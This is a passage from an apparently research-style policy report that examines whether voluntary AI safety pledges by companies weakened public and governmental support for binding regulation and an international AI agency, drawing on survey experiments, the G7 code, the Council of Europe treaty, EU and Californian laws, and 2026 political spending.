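Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on neonicotinoids with an industry-wide pledge. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the description, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant.

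### Why the results differ

Pledges by half an industry had little effect in the earlier experiments, so it is unsurprising that the efforts of a single company, Coca-Cola or Walmart, did not reduce support for regulation either.

The effect of a pledge may also depend on whether the law would require the same practice or go much further. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, told people that companies had adopted practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, then asked about laws that would make those practices compulsory. The announcements could raise support, but the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe a moderate rise in support after commitments by individual firms, particularly among conservatives. One plausible reason is that a company shows a change is affordable when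 it changes its own practices, as DuPont did when it offered to stop making CFCs. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went far beyond the pledge. Food companies in their survey promised to label genetically modified food, while the proposed law would have banned it, so a respondent could reasonably decide that labels were enough.

If this explanation is right, the AI pledges could have moved opinion in both directions. A promise to publish a safety framework could make people more willing to require such frameworks by law, but less interested in an international agency that could block a model. The pledges would then act as a stepping stone in domestic politics and a substitute in international politics. The evidence for this is thin. Kim and colleagues asked about a labelling rule, a ban for lawns and gardens, and a full ban, and found a slight overall rise in support, so a stricter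 law does not always lose support.

The failed replication used the same insecticides and an industry-wide pledge, so neither breadth nor strictness explains its result. Malhotra and colleagues had found clear crowding out on this issue among 2,016 online respondents in 2018. By the time of the replication, more people may have assumed that companies already made such efforts, so hearing about one would have told them little. Or the original study may have overestimated the effect on voters. Nobody has established which explanation is right. The safest reading is that a pledge probably shifts the general public's support for regulation by a few points at most, in a direction that depends on the details.

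Kim and colleagues surveyed only the general public, so this reading does not extend to activists or officials. They also left open whether pledges help companies that lobby regulators directly, or lead campaigners to pressure companies instead of governments. Nobody has repeated the experiments that found the largest effects, which were on the people who put the most effort into regulation.

### When critics expose a shallow pledge

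The substitution claim would be less worrying if exposing a company's weak pledge restored demand for regulation. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested for this effect in 2,112 Swiss adults.

Kolcava expected people to want more government action when they think it will achieve something, and less when they think it will be costly. If companies already seem to be doing a lot, people should expect an extra rule to achieve less and cost more, because companies have already taken the cheap steps. An accusation of greenwashing should reverse both effects and raise demand for regulation.

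Some participants read about voluntary efforts by supermarkets to cut plastic waste or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. Others read the same text followed by a magazine-style article that accused the companies of exaggerating. A third group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. As intended, people who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures as less effective than the neutral group did, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, or about 41% of a standard deviation. But their support for a law to cut disposable products or petrol and diesel cars did not change significantly. Their support for compulsory company reports was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read about the voluntary efforts alone, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

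Responses differed by political group in ways the averages don't show. People on the political left, and those with strong environmental views, wanted less government action after reading about the voluntary efforts, and the accusation did not raise their support above that of the neutral group. People on the right started with lower support, and the accusation tended to raise it. This pattern may not apply to AI, because *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey in seven countries, found no link between political ideology and support for AI regulation.

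Kolcava's result suggests that evidence of broken AI pledges would damage the companies' reputations more than it would increase demand for a law or an agency. Many people are already suspicious. In a June 2026 US poll, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% thought that AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. An accusation would tell the suspicious group little new. Campaigners who want binding rules would probably achieve more by organising the people who agree with them than by waiting for a scandal. Kolcava drew a similar conclusion about environmental petitions and campaigns.

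### How broad the AI pledges were

In the experiments where company pledges weakened support for regulation, the share of the industry that joined mattered most, so the effect of the AI pledges should depend on how large people thought that share was.

In July 2023, an American voter thinking about US law could reasonably have treated the White House pledge as industry-wide. The makers of the best-known chatbots had all signed, and the most obvious company missing was Elon Musk's new company, xAI.

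A comparison with a treaty has to count companies in more countries. No Chinese company signed at the White House, and only three of the 20 eventual Seoul signatories were Chinese. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had signed neither pledge. Coverage also depends on whether one counts companies or capabilities. In May 2024 the Seoul signatories made nearly all of the most capable models, so measured by capabilities, coverage was close to complete until DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made the gap obvious.

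The pledges therefore covered much of the industry that American law would regulate, but a smaller share of the industry that a treaty would. Among the officials surveyed in 2016, even 75% participation lowered support for regulation by only 4 points. If people who wanted worldwide rules reacted similarly, pledges that left out most of the Chinese industry should have done little to satisfy them. The gap could even have strengthened their case, because only binding rules could reach a company that refused to sign. It also gave opponents of regulation an argument, since rules that bind only American companies might help Chinese ones.

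Survey respondents read exactly what share of the industry had joined, while people who heard about the AI pledges had to guess, which complicates the comparison. In its headline about Seoul, the British government described companies "spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East", and a casual reader could easily have taken that to mean the whole world. Crowding out depends on how broad people think participation is, and nobody seems to have measured this for the AI pledges.

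The depth of a pledge is even harder to judge from a news story, because few readers would know whether a company that sets its own risk thresholds has promised much. If AI campaigners resemble the Audubon supporters and petition signatories, shallow pledges should have satisfied them less than deep ones. But a shallow pledge by a whole industry still lowered support for regulation among those two groups by 12 to 15 points, so recognizing that a pledge is weak may not fully protect against its effect.

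### From survey respondents to ministers and diplomats

Voters do not negotiate treaties, and the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues surveyed are the nearest substitute for the people who do, though not a close one. Most worked in local government (76% in 2015 and 80% in 2016). Their most common job titles included council member, commissioner and mayor. The researchers found no substantial difference between levels of government in the 2015 sample, but it included only about 100 federal officials, too few to detect anything except a large difference. The questions concerned American environmental rules, which do not depend on agreement with a foreign government.

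Druckman and Valdes provide some further evidence from a survey experiment with US state legislators on private politics, meaning campaigns that target companies directly. When a constituent's message mentioned private politics, legislators of both parties engaged less with the constituent, and Republicans also became less likely to take policy action. Druckman and Valdes think this happens because legislators become less relevant, and get less credit for any change, when companies can solve the problem themselves.

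Unlike the respondents in these experiments, ministers who hosted the AI pledges could claim credit for them. This could make crowding out stronger, because a successful summit gives a government something to show voters without the years of work that a treaty requires. It could also make crowding out weaker, because a minister whose name is attached to a pledge has a reason to make sure it leads to further action. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because none of them tested a pledge that the respondent had helped to arrange.

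Diplomats also know more than survey respondents, and they act on instructions. Reading about a pledge is unlikely to change what a diplomat thinks of a treaty. But the pledge may still change what a government asks its diplomats to do, if ministers feel less pressure from campaigners or want a reason to delay. So any effect of opinion on treaties probably comes through activists and domestic politicians. The evidence of crowding out is strongest for these groups, but it has not been replicated.

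Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, studied rules for what companies do in other countries, where the home government's law usually does not reach. As the title indicates, voluntary efforts can reduce public pressure for such rules, so crowding out can extend beyond national borders. However, a country can pass a law on its own companies' conduct abroad by itself, while a treaty requires other countries to agree.

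### The missing experiment on AI pledges

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether the AI pledges changed support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg ran the closest experiment. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

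People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to companies and international to national rules, but only by about a quarter as much. In the two countries whose agreement a treaty on frontier AI would need most, support for international rules was weaker. Respondents in China preferred national regulation, and those in the United States had no clear preference. If opinion was similar in 2023, there was little public preference for international rules in either country that a pledge could have weakened. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured government over company rule-making more strongly than others did, which suggests that a pledge might be less likely to satisfy them.

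However, Lundgren and Tallberg measured whom people want to write the rules, without telling anyone that companies had already made promises. Someone can prefer governments in general but still feel less urgency about regulation after hearing that companies have agreed to test their models.

A direct test could randomly assign participants to groups. One group would read only a neutral description of frontier AI, and the others would also read a short, accurate account of the Seoul commitments. To vary perceived breadth without deceiving anyone, some accounts would stress how many leading companies had signed, and others would stress the Chinese developers that had not. To vary perceived depth in the same way, some accounts would describe the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable, and others would add that each company decides what is intolerable. Another group would learn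 that a signatory had broken its promise.

Every participant would then rate three measures: a national law requiring what the companies had promised, a stricter national law, and a treaty with an agency that could inspect companies and block models. Asking about all three would show whether a pledge can raise support for domestic law and lower it for a treaty. Because political demand includes effort as well as opinion, participants should also be able to sign a real petition or give part of their payment to a campaign. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

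The size of the sample depends on the size of the effect. In the Walmart study, 3 points was about one-seventh of a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (21 / d)²

people. For a difference of 3 points this is about 770 people per group, so a study with six groups would need about 4,600. If officials reacted as strongly as those in the 2015 survey did to a broad, shallow pledge, with a fall of 8 points, about 110 per group would be enough. Recruiting a few hundred officials from foreign and technology ministries would be difficult, but their answers would bear more directly on the treaty question than those of any number of voters.

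## What governments did with the pledges

If officials used the pledges in place of a treaty, or as groundwork for one, there should be evidence of it in what they announced, signed and refused. The record begins with a meeting of American and European ministers in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, about seven weeks before the White House commitments.

### A voluntary code before the pledges

In Luleå, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and European Commission Vice President Margrethe Vestager said they would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI and invite other democracies to join. According to NDTV, Vestager expected a draft "within weeks", and Blinken said there was "almost always a gap" between the arrival of a technology and the laws that govern it. Sam Altman, who had proposed an international agency nine days earlier, took part in the talks.

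Vestager wanted to fill the gap before the EU's AI Act took effect. The EU was still negotiating the Act, which would take effect in two and a half to three years at best. Vestager called that "obviously way too late", according to The New Daily's *‘We need to act now’* (2023). The plan was to write non-binding international standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency, present them to the G7 group of large democracies, and encourage companies to sign, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023).

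American and European leaders had settled on a voluntary international code before any company signed at the White House, so the July pledges cannot have caused that choice. But their plan was still loose. The AI section of the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) omits the code and commits the two sides only to extending their existing work on testing and risk management to generative AI.

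### From the White House to the G7

The July pledges gave the planned code much of its content. On 24 July, three days after the White House announcement, Blinken and US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo promised in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* to work through the G7 "to expand and internationalise these commitments". They called the pledges a starting point for limiting near-term risks. The most they hoped for from the G7 was a code of conduct for companies and governments and "common regulatory principles for states". On longer-term risks, they first wanted to build a shared understanding with other governments. Guterres had welcomed calls for a new UN body six days earlier, but neither secretary took up the idea.

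In September, the administration called the pledges a "bridge to government action" and said they complemented three international efforts: the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI, led by Japan; Britain's upcoming summit on AI safety; and the Global Partnership on AI, chaired by India. None of these could bind anyone. The 20 governments the White House had consulted included Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but not China.

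On 30 October, G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI, according to the European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). An administration official later said that the outline of the July pledges had led to the G7 discussions, Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) reported. The code also grew out of a Japanese project in the G7, which Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* describes as converging with the US-EU talks and the White House commitments. Japan had started that project in May, so the G7 would probably have produced a code without the pledges, though perhaps a vaguer one.

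Reporting under the code is voluntary too. At the G7's request, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, built a system in which companies answer standard questions about how they carry out the code's 11 actions. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the task force that advised on the design included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies helped write the questions.

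In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which Roll Call also traced to the July commitments. Within eight months, a promise by seven American companies had shaped texts that the G7 and then all UN members accepted. This was the first step in Abbott and Snidal's path from non-binding text to treaty, but the G7 took its code no further.

American diplomats were negotiating an AI treaty at the Council of Europe during the months of work on the code, so that work did not keep them away from treaty talks.

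### The reasons officials gave

No official appears to have said publicly that the pledges made a treaty or an agency unnecessary. Those who promoted voluntary measures in 2023 usually described them as a way to act before laws were ready. The day before the July announcement, a White House official told reporters that the administration was preparing executive action "where you'll see more of a government role", according to The Washington Times (2023).

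The closest thing to an endorsement of pledges as a method is the Meridian International Center's (2023) write-up of an October 2023 event with Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for digital policy. It called voluntary commitments an "agile and effective strategy" for setting limits on AI, but did not argue against treaties. At a hearing the next month, Senator James Risch asked Fick whether anyone believed that China or Russia would voluntarily follow international norms against their own interests. Fick replied that the State Department was "not naive" about this, according to The Washington Times (2023). Risch was not advocating a treaty either, and complained that Russia did not obey even the UN's simplest rules.

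Washington resisted a new UN institution, but for a different stated reason. In April 2024, Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported on a confidential paper that American diplomats had given to other governments. They called new UN mechanisms "premature" until there was agreement on what existing UN agencies could not do. Since the paper was not meant for the public, the diplomats had less reason to hide an argument that might have sounded too friendly to the companies. But they were still trying to persuade other governments and may have left out their real motives.

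In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Kratsios appealed to national sovereignty. The position had softened only slightly by June 2026, when Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reported that the administration saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues.

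Officials' public statements do not show that they treated the pledges as a replacement for binding international institutions, as the substitution claim requires. The pledges could still have lowered demand for such institutions inside governments, because politicians rarely announce that they have stopped wanting something. A minister could have felt less urgency after the G7 code without ever mentioning it.

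### Pledges that became law

At national and state level, governments did turn parts of the pledges into binding rules.

| Rule | Duties on frontier developers | Closest pledge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Report safety-test results and the protection of model weights to the government | White House | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024, with a code of practice, July 2025 | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents; signatories of the code also write a safety framework | Seoul | Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
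| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Seoul | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Seoul | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Biden signed the executive order on the day the G7 leaders welcomed their code. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry, to require reports from anyone using more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A little over three months after companies had promised to test their models and protect the weights, the government could require them to report on both. The administration was already working on the order when it announced the pledges, so the two are better seen as parts of one plan than as cause and effect. Because Congress had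 not put the requirement into law, Trump could revoke it on the first day of his second term.

The EU's AI Act did not come from the pledges. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of large general-purpose models. The pledges' influence is easier to see in the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the riskiest models should write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each, much as the Seoul signatories had promised. Companies may decline to sign the code, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

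California provides the best evidence for the stepping-stone claim. Legislators found in SB 53 that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This closely follows Wildeford's sequence from company policy to shared promise to law. The idea predated the Seoul summit, since Anthropic had published such a framework months earlier, but the summit spread it to companies that might not otherwise have adopted it.

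The New York legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's SB 53, which has no such ban. Under SB 53, each company still chooses its own risk thresholds, and no official approves a model before release. McCarty's model predicts this kind of law when legislators depend on what companies have already developed and disclosed.

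After co-hosting the Seoul summit, South Korea passed a law in December 2024 that requires safety measures for the largest models. Britain, the other host, has not passed the binding rules on the most powerful models that the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto. Both outcomes followed the same pledge, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than the pledge.

None of this led to an international rule. Governments may feel less need for one when they can bind foreign companies on their own. The AI Act, for example, covers American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe. In September 2023, Axios' *UN deadlocked over regulating AI* argued that effective safeguards did not depend on a new global agency or treaty, and pointed to the coming EU law. If that view spread, pledges that helped to produce domestic laws could have indirectly weakened the case for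 a treaty. Domestic laws could also make a treaty easier to accept, because a government would already impose the same duties itself. The history of the one binding AI treaty of the period supports this second possibility.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join its treaties. The Council began studying rules for AI in 2019, and the resulting treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the treaty negotiations from documents and interviews with participants.

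In a 2021 public consultation, some respondents argued that voluntary measures could complement binding ones or even replace them. Governments chose a binding treaty anyway. They appointed a negotiating committee in 2022, and serious talks began in spring 2023, after EU member states agreed on instructions for the European Commission. The United States was an observer without a vote, but Hoxtell found that it and the Commission dominated the negotiations.

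Their main dispute was over private companies. Early in June 2023 Euractiv reported, in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, that the United States had been trying since the talks began to restrict the binding treaty to public bodies. Its latest proposal, an "opt-in", would apply the treaty only to governments' own use of AI unless a country chose to extend it to companies. American negotiators presented this in Strasbourg in the same week that the United States proposed a voluntary code for companies at the Luleå meeting.

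The European Commission wanted an "opt-out" under which the international AI treaty would cover private companies unless a country exempted them. The talks reached a stalemate. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

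The United States largely won. Under the final text, a country must apply the treaty's principles to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must address the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it can do so either by applying those principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each country must declare which it will do, a requirement the Commission insisted on. PACE, the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, unanimously approved an opinion calling this arrangement a "significant loophole".

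Hoxtell attributes the American position to domestic politics and law. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and existing law gave the president little authority over private developers, so negotiators could accept binding rules only on the government's own use. They had taken this position from the start, before the White House pledges. Companies had little to oppose because the treaty would not create direct duties for them. Their representatives saw this early on, and private-sector attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

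A government could try to meet its binding duty under the treaty to address risks from companies by pointing to promises that its companies had made. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) wrote that this duty does not necessarily require new legislation, and that countries may use "administrative and voluntary measures". It also mentioned industry agreements that support self-regulation and listed the G7 code among the texts that negotiators had taken into account. This is the closest the official record comes to substitution, although the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

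So far no government has said it will rely on company pledges in this way. The EU and Norway declared they would apply the treaty's principles to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without describing them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* contains no other declarations. In October 2026 it listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

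Only the EU had ratified the treaty by then, on 15 May 2026. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, so it was not yet binding on anyone. Hoxtell thought the US was highly unlikely to ratify it under Trump.

Even in force, this treaty would not do what OpenAI's proposed agency was meant to do. It would create a conference of member countries to review how they carry it out, but no inspectors and no authority to stop a model's release. It exempts national security, which the United States had wanted the treaty to cover so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. The Seoul commitments are more demanding on the safety of unreleased models.

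The treaty is therefore evidence against the broadest version of the no-effect claim. Governments were able to negotiate a binding agreement on AI in these years, and the Biden administration was willing to sign one. But it would not accept a treaty that bound American companies, a position it had taken before the pledges existed.

### Other reasons for the missing agency

The pledges can explain American policy only while American officials cared about them, which was at most the 18 months between the White House announcement in July 2023 and Trump's return to office. The Trump administration rejects global governance on grounds of sovereignty, so it does not need the pledges as a reason to oppose an international agency. Even during those 18 months, several other obstacles stood in the way of an agency.

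An agency that could inspect every frontier AI developer would need both the United States and China to take part. China did not join the Council of Europe talks, and in 2023 it launched its own AI governance initiative. The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, told Axios that many efforts were "non-starters" because China or developing countries would not support them. Rivalry between the United States and China probably explains most of why there is no worldwide inspectorate, and the pledges could have contributed little to its absence. But the rivalry does not explain why the United States and its allies created no agency among themselves, and the pledges may be part of the reason for that.

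Biden's party and its allies held 51 of the 100 Senate seats in 2023 and 2024, so with every senator voting, a treaty would have needed at least 16 Republican votes to reach a two-thirds majority. Presidents often use executive agreements instead, which do not need a two-thirds vote, but they cannot use one to let foreign inspectors into private laboratories without authority from Congress. An international inspection agency therefore depended on a Congress that had not passed even a domestic law on frontier AI. The pledges could have eased the pressure on Congress, but nothing in the record of 2023 suggests that the pressure would otherwise have been strong enough to move the many opponents of regulation whose votes were needed.

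To verify compliance with a binding AI treaty, inspectors would have to find the large data centres, establish what their chips had been computing, and judge whether the resulting model was dangerous. In 2023 governments had no agreed method for the last two tasks, so an agency with real powers would have taken years to build even with full political support. The pledges probably helped more than they hurt here, because companies that test for dangerous abilities and publish their methods give future inspectors something to start from. A treaty without inspections was still possible, and the Council of Europe's members agreed to one under which they review one another's conduct.

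Leaders disagreed about the risk from AI. The day before the Luleå meeting, Altman and other technology leaders had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Blinken and Raimondo, writing in July, were mainly concerned with false information, bias, misuse and repression. Leaders who wanted a new institution also disagreed about whether it should help countries build AI or restrict them. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* points out that Sunak proposed something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, while Altman wanted something like the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate.

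Of these obstacles, disagreement about the risk is the one the pledges could most easily have affected, because beliefs about danger can change quickly and a public promise by the leading developers could change them. The pledges could have reassured ministers that companies had the problem under control. They could also have alarmed ministers, because a government that publishes a promise to test for weapons-building and self-copying has accepted that those dangers are plausible. Axios noted that in the past the UN had regulated emerging risks only after catastrophes. By that standard, a new agency was unlikely with or without the pledges, because AI had not yet caused a catastrophe.

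Guterres had promised that a UN advisory body of experts would set out the options, and it was the only official group directly invited to propose an agency. In its final report, in September 2024, the body considered an agency with the power to monitor and enforce, but decided not to recommend one at that stage. It instead proposed lighter measures, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and said a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

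Company influence is a fair concern, since James Manyika of Google co-chaired the panel and its members included executives from OpenAI and Microsoft. But the panel described existing voluntary arrangements as a patchwork with large gaps. It counted seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. It still thought an agency premature. The General Assembly followed the panel's advice in August 2025 by creating the scientific panel and the dialogue, neither of which can bind a government or a company.

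## What companies did when binding rules were proposed

Between 2023 and 2026, no government presented the companies with a draft treaty on AI inspections, so they never had to support or oppose one. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington did propose laws, and the companies' responses are the best, though imperfect, guide to what they would have wanted from an international agency. A company can sincerely want such an agency and still dislike a California bill. If companies made pledges to forestall law, we would expect them to have resisted these bills and cited their voluntary efforts as the reason.

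### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

OpenAI cited its own safety work in this way ten months before the White House commitments. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reconstructed the company's lobbying from documents TIME obtained from the European Commission. The draft AI Act placed strict duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In June 2022, OpenAI staff told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk by default.

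In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper that described at length how the company prevented misuse of its models and called this approach "industry-leading". OpenAI then objected that, despite these measures, the proposed wording might classify all of its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for TIME, summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI was less explicit than that, and a Commission source told TIME that the company's staff at the June meeting never said their efforts should earn them lighter rules.

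The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It left out an amendment the company had opposed, which would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also put large general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI said it supported. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar outcomes, so the documents do not show how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

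While these negotiations continued, Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he wanted an agency to license the most powerful AI systems and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. Later that month he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then took the remark back. The two positions are compatible if licensing was meant for dangerous future systems and the Act applied to existing ones like GPT-3. They also suited OpenAI commercially, because the products it was selling would face only light rules, while strict rules would apply to products that did not exist yet.

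### A code of conduct in place of the law

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the Act's planned duties on foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, with what they called "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report published by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The code would carry no penalties at first, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported. Developers would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and the law would focus on how people used AI.

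The three governments wanted the code to follow the G7's Hiroshima principles, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. G7 leaders had welcomed those voluntary principles three weeks earlier. The White House pledges had helped to shape the principles, and within four months of the pledges, the three governments were using the principles to argue against binding law.

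The companies behind this argument had not signed the White House pledges. Mistral, a Paris start-up advised by a former French digital minister, and Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, pressed their governments to resist obligations on foundation models. They feared that compliance would burden young European firms more than their much richer American rivals. Mistral later joined the Seoul commitments.

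The attempt failed, and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the models that posed the greatest risks. The EU can now enforce these rules with penalties, as BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* notes. The European Parliament had already voted for the law and was determined to keep it, so a voluntary code could not displace it. The proposal for an international agency had no parliament behind it, so a similar argument against it might have met less resistance.

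When the EU published its code of practice in July 2025, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Meta had joined the White House and Seoul commitments, so it was willing to make safety promises, but not to tie them to a law it disliked.

### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

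OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill within months of promising in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier AI because the technology was important to national security, and that the bill could drive talent out of the state. Meta warned that developers would stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they could be held liable for how others used them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, also campaigned against the bill.

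The bill's sponsor, Wiener, made the most use of the pledges. He replied to OpenAI that SB 1047 would require large developers to do what they had already committed to doing, namely test their models for catastrophic risks. This is how pledges should work according to the stepping-stone claim, because a company that has publicly promised something finds it harder to call the same thing unreasonable.

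Anthropic objected to the first version of the bill, and Wiener then dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill.

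Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and so might give the public a false sense of security. Industry opposition may well have influenced him, but his stated reason doesn't support the idea that voluntary commitments had made the law unnecessary.

SB 53, the narrower law that California passed a year later, required no audits and created no new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August 2025 asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Because the federal agreements were voluntary, this would have let a voluntary arrangement replace a legal duty. The final law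 included no such general exemption.

### The campaign for federal preemption

OpenAI had already proposed a larger exchange of the same type. In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI policy, the company suggested a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the federal government on security and testing and get relief from state AI laws. Of these cases, this comes closest to a company offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for avoiding binding rules, though the rules were state laws rather than international ones.

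Congress came close to preempting state AI laws without setting a national standard to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had argued against the ban in the *New York Times*. He noted that leading developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but said they might stop as their commercial incentives changed, so he wanted a national law requiring them to publish. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He could do this without Congress, but he could not repeal the laws by order.

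The dispute then moved into the 2026 congressional elections, where two networks of political action committees spent heavily. One, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of political spending. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it supports candidates who see "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and that its advocacy group, Public First Action, opposes federal efforts to cancel state AI laws.

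The figures below come from Citation Needed, a July announcement by Anthropic (2026), Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($40 million, which may not be used to influence elections) |
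| Money raised | $80.8 million | Over $80 million by June 2026, before the second half of Anthropic's gift |
| Largest contest, a New York primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Stan reported that AI committees of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost the primary to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks became cautious after the primaries. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's side then lost the general-election race on which the group had spent the most, for a Senate seat in South Carolina.

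Donors were pulling away from Leading the Future well before election day. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group reported no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Hashim and Irwin judged that federal preemption without an equivalent national standard had become politically untenable. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

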